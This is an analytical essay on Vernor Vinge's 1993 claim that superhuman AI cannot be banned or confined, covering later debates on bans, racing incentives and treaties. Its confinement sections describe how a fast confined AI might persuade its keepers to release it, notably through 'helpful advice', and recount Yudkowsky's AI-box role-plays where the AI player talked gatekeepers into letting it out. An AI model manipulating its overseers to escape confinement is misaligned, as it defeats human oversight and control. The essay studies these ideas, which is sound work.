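# Vinge's 1993 argument that superhuman AI can be neither prevented nor confined

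## What Vinge argued in 1993

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, for which he won several Hugo Awards. In March 1993 he told a NASA symposium that technology would produce minds greater than human ones within about thirty years. He called this event the Singularity. He also argued that no law could prevent it, and that nobody could safely lock up such a mind or bind it with rules. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the written version of the talk, is twelve pages long and covers prevention and confinement in a section headed "Can the Singularity be Avoided?".

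The NASA Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held the symposium, VISION-21, in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March. According to NASA's record of *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted people to think about the technologies that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. The four keynote speakers included Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who ran a workshop that took up Vinge's theme. According to the workshop notes in the printed proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), Moravec assumed that intelligent machines would keep a drive to compete because their makers would have designed them to win markets, but people in the audience doubted that the drive would survive in minds that were practically immortal and beyond human comprehension.

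### The Singularity and Good's machine

By 1993, Vinge had been writing about the Singularity for ten years. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first in print on the subject. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress that keeps accelerating. Vinge used the word more specifically, for technology creating entities with greater than human intelligence and bringing history to a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

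The definition includes both a cause (superhuman minds) and its consequence (the failure of earlier models of the future). Vinge kept both parts when he answered his critics in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998). There he reduced his position to two claims. The first was that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly bring superhuman intelligence, and the second was that the progress that followed would be qualitatively harder to understand than any before it.

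Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might wake up together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend heavily on hardware, and Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He revisited the essay in 2003 and still found the range reasonable, as his notes in a later reprint show (Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*). As of December 2026, four years of that range remain.

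Vinge expected the change to be fast because a more intelligent mind would speed up all technical progress, including progress in making minds more intelligent. He took this step of the argument from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

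Good's proviso is odd because it requires a machine that is already under enough control to give honest advice about how to control it. Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that he had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". In particular, Vinge denied that such a machine would be anybody's tool. Much of his argument can be read as a case that nobody can guarantee the proviso will hold.

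### The premises

Vinge did not number his steps, but they separate cleanly.

1. If the Singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so a law or custom against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge granted his opponents the most favourable case, in which every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He thought progress would continue anyway.

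2. Physical confinement fails. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people examine and use the results of superhuman machines while keeping the machines themselves shut in. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", since a mind that thinks much faster than its keepers would find a way to talk itself free.

3. Built-in rules fail too, for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", and people in competition with one another would favour the more dangerous machine.

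4. The outcome could therefore be "pretty bad". The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility.

Vinge's claims about bans and rules both depend on competition between developers. A world government that really ended that competition would remove the basis for both. His claim about confinement would still stand, because it concerns a mind and its keepers and would hold even for a single careful laboratory with no rivals. Someone who wants to reject Vinge's conclusion therefore has to answer at least two separate arguments.

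Vinge was also more confident in some of these claims than in others. He stated flatly that bans would fail, but qualified his claim about rules with "I think". He supported all the claims with analogies and general observations about human rivalry, and gave no measurements or detailed example of a technology that a ban had failed to stop. He gave no probability of extinction, and considered it more frightening that minds of roughly human quality might be used as components of larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing. Later in the essay he described a far happier future, with immortality and continued progress, and found it almost as alien. The last premise is about what could happen once people can no longer prevent it.

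### The conditions under which it might never happen

Vinge's argument holds only if the Singularity is possible, and he spent a long paragraph on the possibility that it is not. He cited two well-known critics of machine intelligence, Roger Penrose and John Searle. Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding involves something no algorithm can do. Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that a program does not understand symbols just by manipulating them.

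Vinge allowed that either Penrose's or Searle's critique, if valid, might mean no Singularity. If Penrose is right, some intellectual work may be beyond any computer. Searle's argument, however, allows for a machine that outperforms people at everything without understanding anything. Such a machine would meet Good's definition on its natural reading. Competitors would want it just as much as one that understood, and it would be just as hard to contain. Vinge therefore conceded more to Searle than he needed to, probably because he pictured the Singularity as machines that "wake up".

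He then turned to hardware, describing an August 1992 workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel supercomputers. The participants largely agreed that minds can exist outside biology, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

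If hardware had kept improving at a steady rate, even the largest of these gaps would only have delayed the Singularity. At one doubling every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about twenty years to close and a factor of ten billion about sixty-six. For the Singularity never to arrive, hardware would have to stop improving, and Vinge described how that might happen. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and in the early 2000s the performance curves would "begin to level off". The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing in them would ever wake up. Vinge wrote that people would probably regard this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

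That levelling-off has not happened. Single-processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but chipmakers kept adding transistors and running many processors in parallel, and the computing power available for AI is still growing fast in 2026.

The one symptom of failure that Vinge told his audience to look for is therefore absent. But by 2003 he had decided that his paragraph on hardware missed the strongest objection, which was that people might build machines with all the raw power of a brain and never learn to organise the parts. He half-jokingly put this as a law that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of the software's effectiveness would then require squaring the power of the hardware, so that a thousandfold gain would have to become a millionfold gain, and then a trillionfold one. Vinge took the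 possibility seriously. In September 1998 he had ranked "no Singularity", for this reason, as the second most likely outcome, after a very sudden takeoff, and in 2007 he gave a whole talk on what happens if the Singularity does not occur.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge named two trends to watch, large software projects and the application of biological models to massively parallel systems. AI has since advanced mainly through the second. Developers train neural networks on parallel hardware instead of coding their abilities line by line, which avoids much of the software problem that worried him.

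### What people can still choose

After calling the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, Vinge closed the section with a concession: "And yet ... we are the initiators". He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". On this view, people can still influence much of how the Singularity happens, though Vinge admitted that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

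The nudge Vinge had in mind was Intelligence Amplification, by which he meant making people more capable through networks, interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He thought this was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, and he had hoped it would also be safer. By the end of the essay he was sure only that it might give people more options. He warned that amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and that human brains evolved through a long history of deadly competition, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

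In his 2003 notes, Vinge tied the value of foresight to the speed of the transition. In a "hard takeoff", the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and Vinge thought planning for it would be very difficult, especially if an arms race between states had set it off. A "soft takeoff" takes decades or more than a century, which leaves time to experiment. The 1993 essay doesn't make this distinction, so its concession is hard to use, because readers can't tell from the essay alone how much freedom the initiators have.

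### The two versions of the text

The essay in the proceedings is the same text that Vinge put on his website. A "slightly changed version", in his words, appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. A shorter text also circulates (Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*), and the 2013 reprint follows it closely. Several of the changes affect the argument.

| Passage | Original | Shorter text |
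|---|---|---|
| Bans | Laws and customs, with an allusion to the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* | Only "forbidding such things" |
| Escape | "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free" | "a way to escape" |
| Rules | "strict enough to be safe", with Asimov's Laws as the example | "strict enough to be effective", with no example |
| Lesser minds | Good's "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you | Absent |

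The second change matters most. In the original, the prisoner escapes through the "helpful advice" its keepers want from it, and they cannot close that route without giving up the benefit. "A way to escape" might mean any flaw in the confinement, and a reader may reasonably answer that the confinement should be made more secure. The 2013 reprint restores the mention of Asimov and, in a note, Good's rule, but not the "helpful advice", so readers who know the essay from that anthology have read the weaker version of the argument.

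### How Bostrom and Yudkowsky met the idea

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's idea because conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point for long. Participants included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the two best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people, including Good and Drexler. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

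Bostrom, one of the thirteen, distinguished three claims combined in the word "singularity". These were that progress becomes extremely rapid, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can know what follows. He doubted the third, because if it were true, people could not foresee the effects of their actions and would have no reason to try to steer the event. He expected that, barring a serious mistake, the makers of a superintelligence would determine its values, and that those values would determine what came afterwards. This resembles Vinge's remark about initial conditions, though Bostrom did not say he had borrowed the idea, and he did not discuss bans or confinement. His comment shows that he knew Vinge's concept by 1998, but not that he drew on Vinge's premises about control.

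In a message to the list on 11 September, Yudkowsky (1998) told Hanson that Vinge had not invented the Singularity but was "the person who noticed it". Yudkowsky described his own conception as recognisably an instance of Vinge's, with positive feedback added as a principle.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post dated 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled taking a copy of "True Names" out of the library and reading, on page 47, Vinge's sentence about human history reaching "a kind of singularity". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published an essay, "Staring Into The Singularity", but by the time of the post he had come to think large parts of it were wrong. He did not say what year he visited the library.

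The book was Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, published in 1987, six years before the NASA talk. The sentence that struck Yudkowsky is about the breakdown of prediction and contains nothing about bans, confinement or rules. In 1998, Yudkowsky did not treat the Singularity as something to prevent. He allowed that superhuman minds might take humanity apart "for spare atoms", but asked why anyone should delay the Singularity even if they could.

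## Whether competition defeats every ban

Vinge held that any ban on advances in automation, even one imposed by thoroughly frightened governments, would only ensure "that someone else will get them first". This claim covers the many small steps towards superhuman AI as well as the last one. It assumes that each advance is so valuable to whoever has it that somebody will always break the ban or stay outside it.

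### Drexler, Joy and Kurzweil on stopping a technology

Drexler had already considered ways to halt AI and nanotechnology (the building of things atom by atom) in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), and rejected each of them. He argued that researchers who abstain leave the work to others, and that a country that bans the work lets a more repressive state take the lead, which he compared to disarming alone "in a situation where resistance cannot work". He thought a verified worldwide ban more promising, but hard to define and to verify. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which helps negotiators define what they are forbidding, whereas ordinary computing leads to AI "in small steps", each with its own medical, military or economic benefit. Inspectors can also find a reactor more easily than a piece of software. Military force would not solve the problem, because one power would have to occupy its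 nuclear-armed rivals and then monitor the whole world, itself included, indefinitely.

Drexler also wrote that only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development indefinitely, and he judged such policing roughly as dangerous as the technology it would stop. He was writing there about nanotechnology, but his reasons against a worldwide ban also cover AI. His conclusion was milder than Vinge's, as he wanted activists to press for selective delay so that defences would be ready before the dangers arrived. Vinge's essay refers to Drexler's ideas on confinement but does not credit him with the case against bans, although their arguments are similar.

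In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued the opposite in *Wired* magazine. He called for relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. As Joy explained it, such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so an American programme would have ended up arming rogue states and terrorists. Vinge did not consider that a country in that position has a selfish reason not to develop the technology first. The reasoning partly applies to AI, since a trained model is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy once someone has stolen or published it. Joy admitted that inspection would be harder than for weapons, because companies everywhere would be pursuing these technologies for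 profit.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He called giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations" and predicted that broad bans would drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He added that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because it grows out of miniaturisation across all of industry. Yet he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, against building machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. He said that he and Joy both accepted some bans but disagreed about how broad they should be.

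Kurzweil's economic argument works against a ban by one country alone but is much weaker against a ban that every competitor observes. Whether competitors would observe one depends on what each expects to gain by cheating.

### A two-state game

A simple game makes those expectations explicit, using numbers invented for this report. Two states each decide whether to build superhuman AI or hold back. A state that builds alone and keeps control of its AI gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If both build and keep control, or if both hold back, each gets 0. If either state loses control, both lose 100, even if one held back. In the first version of the game, the risk of losing control is *p* whether one state builds or both do.

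A state that builds alone then expects 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which equals 10 − 110*p*. The table gives one state's expected result at two levels of risk.

| Risk and choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, build | +4.5 | −5 |
| 5%, hold back | 0 | −14.5 |
| 20%, build | −12 | −20 |
| 20%, hold back | 0 | −28 |

At a 5 per cent risk, building is better for each state whatever its rival does, so both build. Each then expects −5, although each would have expected 0 if neither had built. Vinge described this situation, in which governments understand the danger and build anyway.

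Once *p* exceeds 10/110, or about 9 per cent, neither state gains by breaking a pact that the other is keeping. At 20 per cent, a state that builds alone has an expected loss of 12. But a state that knows its rival is building still does better to build too, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on how much the states trust each other. At a 20 per cent risk, a state should hold back as long as it puts the chance of its rival building below 60 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, it should hold back only if it puts that chance below 10 per cent, so even a slight suspicion is enough to start the race.

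The result also depends on whether a second project adds its own danger. If each project carries a separate risk above 10 per cent, a state does best to hold back even when its rival is building, because the danger its own project would add outweighs the disadvantage of not building.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, reached a similar conclusion with different numbers. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she compared an ordinary arms race with a "suicide race", in which anyone who builds the AI destroys everybody. In her intermediate case, with a 50 per cent chance of destruction, each player should do whatever the other does. She also built a spreadsheet model in which the rival spends nothing on safety and an AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. Even then, the better choice was to put everything into safety and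 give up the chance of winning, because the model lets the rival benefit from half of that safety work. Grace considers these models flawed, but uses them to show that the case for racing depends on quantities that few people have tried to estimate.

The game shows that Vinge's argument that control would fail weakens his argument that competition must drive everyone to keep building. Being first benefits a builder only if it keeps control, and Vinge denied that a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool. A government that believed his whole essay would put *p* close to 1 and see no reason to race.

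Vinge's argument can survive this in some cases. He did not think that losing control would certainly be a disaster, and if that outcome is scored at −20 instead of −100, building alone is worthwhile until the risk reaches one in three. Governments may also disagree about the risk, and one government that thinks it is low is enough to start the race. A state that puts the risk at 5 per cent will build whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20 per cent will then build too, because its expected payoff is −20 if it builds and −28 if it doesn't.

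His best reply, though, comes from the small steps that Drexler described. Governments face a long series of decisions about slightly better systems, rather than a single decision to build superhuman AI. Each system brings benefits, and nobody knows which is the last safe one. Suppose that ten successive advances each offer the prize of 10 and carry a 2 per cent risk of losing control. Building is the better choice every time, yet the chance of losing control at some point is about 18 per cent. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". On this reading, governments can be in deadly fear of superhuman AI and still take every step towards it. A ban would have to stop them well before the danger, at a line that looks arbitrary, and make them give up real benefits.

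### The record of restraint

No government has tried to ban superhuman AI, so the historical evidence bears only on the broader claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace thinks the record contradicts that claim, citing nuclear power, genetically modified food, human genetic engineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus, among other examples. US regulators barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, and estimates the forgone value at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Grace also points out that economic pressure to develop a technology is often weak even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously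 tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Lists like these are skewed because people compile them by looking for restraint. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg includes failures as well. He describes how the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading in the 1990s and failed, largely because code crosses borders so easily. Decades of drug prohibition have held back scientific research on drugs more than their production. As an example of successful restraint, he cites the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before anyone had used such a weapon in battle.

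Human cloning is the clearest example of a technology that somebody could have exploited first but nobody did. Most countries banned reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Sandberg thinks the bans held because very few people wanted clones. If so, they are weak evidence about whether a ban would hold for a technology that everyone wants. Grace considers human genetic modification a stronger example, because it could make a country more competitive, yet countries avoid it without any agreement between them. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm by editing the genes of embryos that became babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no international race followed.

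Biological weapons fit Vinge's prediction more closely. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then expanded its own programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992. Joy's precedent was therefore already weak when he wrote, because the Soviet Union had gone ahead after the Americans stopped. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet programme brought no decisive advantage. The case supports Vinge's view that some will cheat on a ban, but not his view of how much they gain by it.

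Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and secretly, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. AI in 2026 fits both descriptions. Training the strongest models requires enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but the incentives are very strong, there are many developers, and a finished model is a file that is easy to copy. A ban would therefore have a better chance of stopping new training than of recalling a model already in circulation.

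None of the bans that Sandberg studied was completely effective. One violation of a cloning ban produces one child, but one violation of a ban on superhuman AI might be enough to defeat its purpose, so some writers return to Drexler's fear of universal policing. Two of them, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, expect that a long ban would need a global police state once ordinary computers can run dangerous AI. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that regulation of other technologies has not led to one. The historical point is fair, but most of those technologies did not become cheaper to build in secret every year, as AI may.

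### Bostrom's conjecture and the timing of a pause

Bostrom stated the idea of inevitability more carefully in 2009. His technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes, holds that if development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Vinge asserted that progress would continue, while Bostrom left open whether those efforts would. The conjecture does not mention competition, and because it gives no date, it allows for a ban that delays a technology by a century. It resembles Vinge's claim, but its wording does not show that Bostrom drew on it. Sandberg treats the conjecture as a reason to coordinate so that the most dangerous capabilities never arrive.

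Bostrom's latest published view is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people now alive, who will die of something else if AI does not transform medicine. If success would give a person with forty years left another thousand, developing superintelligence raises that person's life expectancy at any risk of death below 96 per cent. On this reasoning, Bostrom accepts even high probabilities of catastrophe in many of his models. For many settings, he favours moving quickly to AI of broadly human ability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

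Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes Nick Bostrom's retort to those who warn that everyone dies if anyone builds such a machine, which is that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The argument depends heavily on whose interests count. The online version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that he set aside the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's whole future, which would favour more patience. The paper also assumes that somebody can choose the timing, contrary to Vinge's premise. A developer with close rivals can pause only while its lead lasts, unless they pause too.

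### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky at first came close to Vinge's conclusion but later moved far from it. His early citations of the 1993 essay do not credit Vinge with the argument about bans. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, cites the essay for the term "Singularity". Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, quotes Vinge's remark that a dog's mind would gain no human insight by running faster.

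In that chapter Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, or a majority in a legislature, and can survive some defectors. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money. He wrote that halting a technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy", and that slowing one down is majoritarian and merely difficult. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was far easier than changing world politics, so he preferred the local strategy of building a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one. Unlike Vinge's, his reason for doubting a halt did not depend on competitive advantage. He argued that if enough people try, someone will eventually succeed, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually turn up the ace of clubs.

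In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every advanced AI chip sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a halt at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They proposed making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

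Yudkowsky still believed that one defector could ruin everyone, but he no longer expected a small team to solve the safety problem in time. His proposal answers Vinge by reducing what a cheat can expect to gain. In the two-state game at a 5 per cent risk, a lone builder expects to gain 4.5, so a guaranteed penalty of 5 would remove the incentive to build alone. Drexler had rejected force because nobody can see software from outside, but Yudkowsky's proposal relies on chips and data centres, which inspectors can count.

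In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, well below what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2023. There is no natural stopping point, so the draft sets an artificial one that inspectors can measure. It would also ban some research, since better algorithms could make smaller runs dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

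### Followers, chips and promises of control

The effect of a halt by the leading companies would depend on how closely others follow them. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download and which did about as well as o1 on many math and programming tests. If only American companies stopped, others could soon reach where they left off. This supports Vinge's argument, though a company that learns from the leader's products might slow down once it had no leader to follow.

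Hardware is harder to copy. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls did not prevent DeepSeek's R1 model, but they show that one state can obstruct another by restricting its supply of chips, which Vinge did not foresee. The United States uses the controls to stay ahead, however, and a rival subject to them has little reason to see them as an offer of mutual restraint.

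In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to work together on the risks but set no limits on what anyone builds. A year later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

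A promise to keep control is different from a promise not to build. If a promise to keep control made AI safer, it would help everyone in a race already under way, but in the two-state game, lowering the risk from 20 to 5 per cent also removes the reason to hold back. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to stop developing more capable systems, so Vinge's prediction about frightened governments remains untested.

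## Whether a superhuman mind can be kept confined

A ban on further work would not settle what to do with a superhuman machine that already existed. According to Vinge, Drexler proposed containing it with "rules or physical confinement".

### What Drexler proposed in 1986

*Engines of Creation* contains a detailed design for confinement, but Drexler meant it for replicators, molecular machines that can copy themselves. His sealed laboratory is about the size of a thumb. The work space at its centre is no wider than a human hair and is surrounded by sensors, a demolition charge and a shell of diamond composite. Any attempt to break through the sensors sets off the charge, which destroys the contents. Only information can leave the laboratory, and Drexler wanted a public safety review before anyone used a new design outside.

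For AI, Drexler relied on methods that engineers use to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Engineers duplicate a component so that the system survives if one copy fails, and they vary the designs so that a single flaw does not disable every copy. Drexler wanted AI systems to contain many parts that would check one another, much as scientists do. He thought only some AIs had to be trustworthy, as long as those could help people plan precautions against the rest.

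Vinge's summary of Drexler is only partly fair. Drexler did want AI systems that people could trust, but he hoped to get them through redundancy and mutual checking rather than commands like Asimov's Laws. The physical confinement in his 1986 book is for replicators, and the chapter on strategy proposes none for AI. He warned that "no fixed wall will be proof against large-scale, organized malice". He explained in a note that his laboratories could hold their contents because the work space was too small for any large system, malicious or not. Some later writing on AI confinement credits the book with the idea of locking up superhuman machines, in words close to Vinge's.

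A laboratory working on replicators is safe if it releases only information and people check the designs before building them, because a replicator is dangerous only as a physical object. But a superhuman mind could do harm with information alone, by influencing what people believe and do.

Vinge and Drexler both assumed that an electronic mind might work a million times faster than a human one, but they drew opposite conclusions. Drexler calculated that a year's use of such machines would give their owners a million years' worth of engineering, enough to design defences against almost anything. They would also find and correct errors a million times faster than people, and would have more time for second thoughts. Drexler had in mind machines that worked for their owners, whereas Vinge imagined one that wanted to get out.

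### The locked house

Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had "little doubt" that within some years of the readers' own time, the readers could come up with helpful advice for their masters that would also set the readers free.

At that ratio, a minute outside lasts 1.9 years inside. Even if a keeper types quickly, at ten characters a second, the prisoner waits about 28 hours for each character. If the keeper takes eight hours to make a decision, the prisoner has about 900 years to prepare its next message. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside are some 57,000 years inside. At lower speeds, the times inside would be proportionally shorter.

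| Speed of the prisoner | One outside minute | Wait for each typed character | Three outside weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times human | 1.9 years | 28 hours | 57,000 years |
| 1,000 times human | 17 hours | 100 seconds | 57 years |
| 30 times human | 30 minutes | 3 seconds | 1.7 years |

The prisoner's speed is also a disadvantage, because it receives little information for each year it experiences. Five years inside are less than three minutes outside, in which a keeper who never pauses can type about 1,600 characters, or less than a page. Over the whole 57,000 years, the prisoner receives 18 million characters, roughly the contents of thirty long books. It has time to plan, to imagine how its keepers might react and to polish every sentence, but speed gives it no information about who the keepers are or what they want.

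Vinge's comparison of a confined AI to a person locked in a house assumes that the prisoner understands people. Readers can easily miss this because they imagine themselves in the house, with their own knowledge of people. A machine might lack that knowledge, and in 1993 a careful keeper could have hoped to withhold it. Developers of today's language models supply it from the start by training the models on an enormous quantity of human writing before anyone considers confining them. Such a model may have little information about its particular keepers, but its training data includes plenty of material on how people persuade one another.

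### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the house has a human mind that runs very fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be better in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference by remarking that a dog's mind would gain no human insight by running faster. He thought the strong kind was the better guide to life after the Singularity, but his argument against confinement depends only on the weak kind, because if people can't confine a fast human mind, they presumably can't confine a cleverer one.

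Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He added a third form, collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing group.

The first two match Vinge's pair closely. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's concept, Bostrom wrote that the first "(weak) superintelligences" might be uploads, meaning human minds copied into computers. His 2003 guide to transhumanism also uses the example of the speeded-up dog. He probably took the distinction from Vinge, but the 1998 comment does not credit Vinge with it.

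### Yudkowsky's AI-box tests

In 2002 Yudkowsky used a role-play to try to settle an argument about confining AI. His opponents proposed keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel, and said they could not imagine any words that would make them release it. Yudkowsky played the AI and one of them played the gatekeeper, in a private chat that lasted at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky paid if the gatekeeper held out.

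Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let Yudkowsky out. He later played three more games, after people offered to bet thousands of dollars that he would fail. These players seemed to him more curious than convinced that an AI could never persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

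Both players promised to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky didn't want sceptics to read the winning argument and decide it would not have worked on them. The secrecy also stops anyone from judging whether the argument would work on a trained guard. He rightly called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that some people who feel certain they would hold out are mistaken, even when the persuader is only human, but five games with volunteers and no real danger can't show how often a real keeper would give in.

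Some rules favoured the AI. The AI's player decided the result of every simulated test, so a gatekeeper who demanded a cure for cancer had to accept that the AI had produced one. Other rules favoured the gatekeeper. The AI's player had no extra time to think and could not offer a real reward or win by a trick.

That last rule excluded escape through helpful advice, the route that Vinge described. The person playing the AI did not win if the gatekeeper accepted a gift that would have let a real AI escape. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which such a gift would count, but left it to others to try. His account of the tests does not mention Vinge, so their shared conclusion is not evidence that he drew on Vinge's argument.

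### Learning from scarce data

Yudkowsky addressed the prisoner's lack of information in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which humanity is the fast mind in the box. The stars begin to flicker, sending about one bit a second, and people receive some four million bits over six or seven weeks. Another message arrives every ten years. The people in the story are cleverer on average than real ones, and they work out much of the physics of the universe outside, whose inhabitants have badly underestimated them. Half a billion years pass for the humans during three alien days, a ratio of about 60 billion to one, which is 60,000 times the ratio Vinge used.

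The story illustrates how inefficiently people use evidence. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted that there is a mathematical limit, since nobody can expect one bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he argued that this limit is far above what human scientists achieve.

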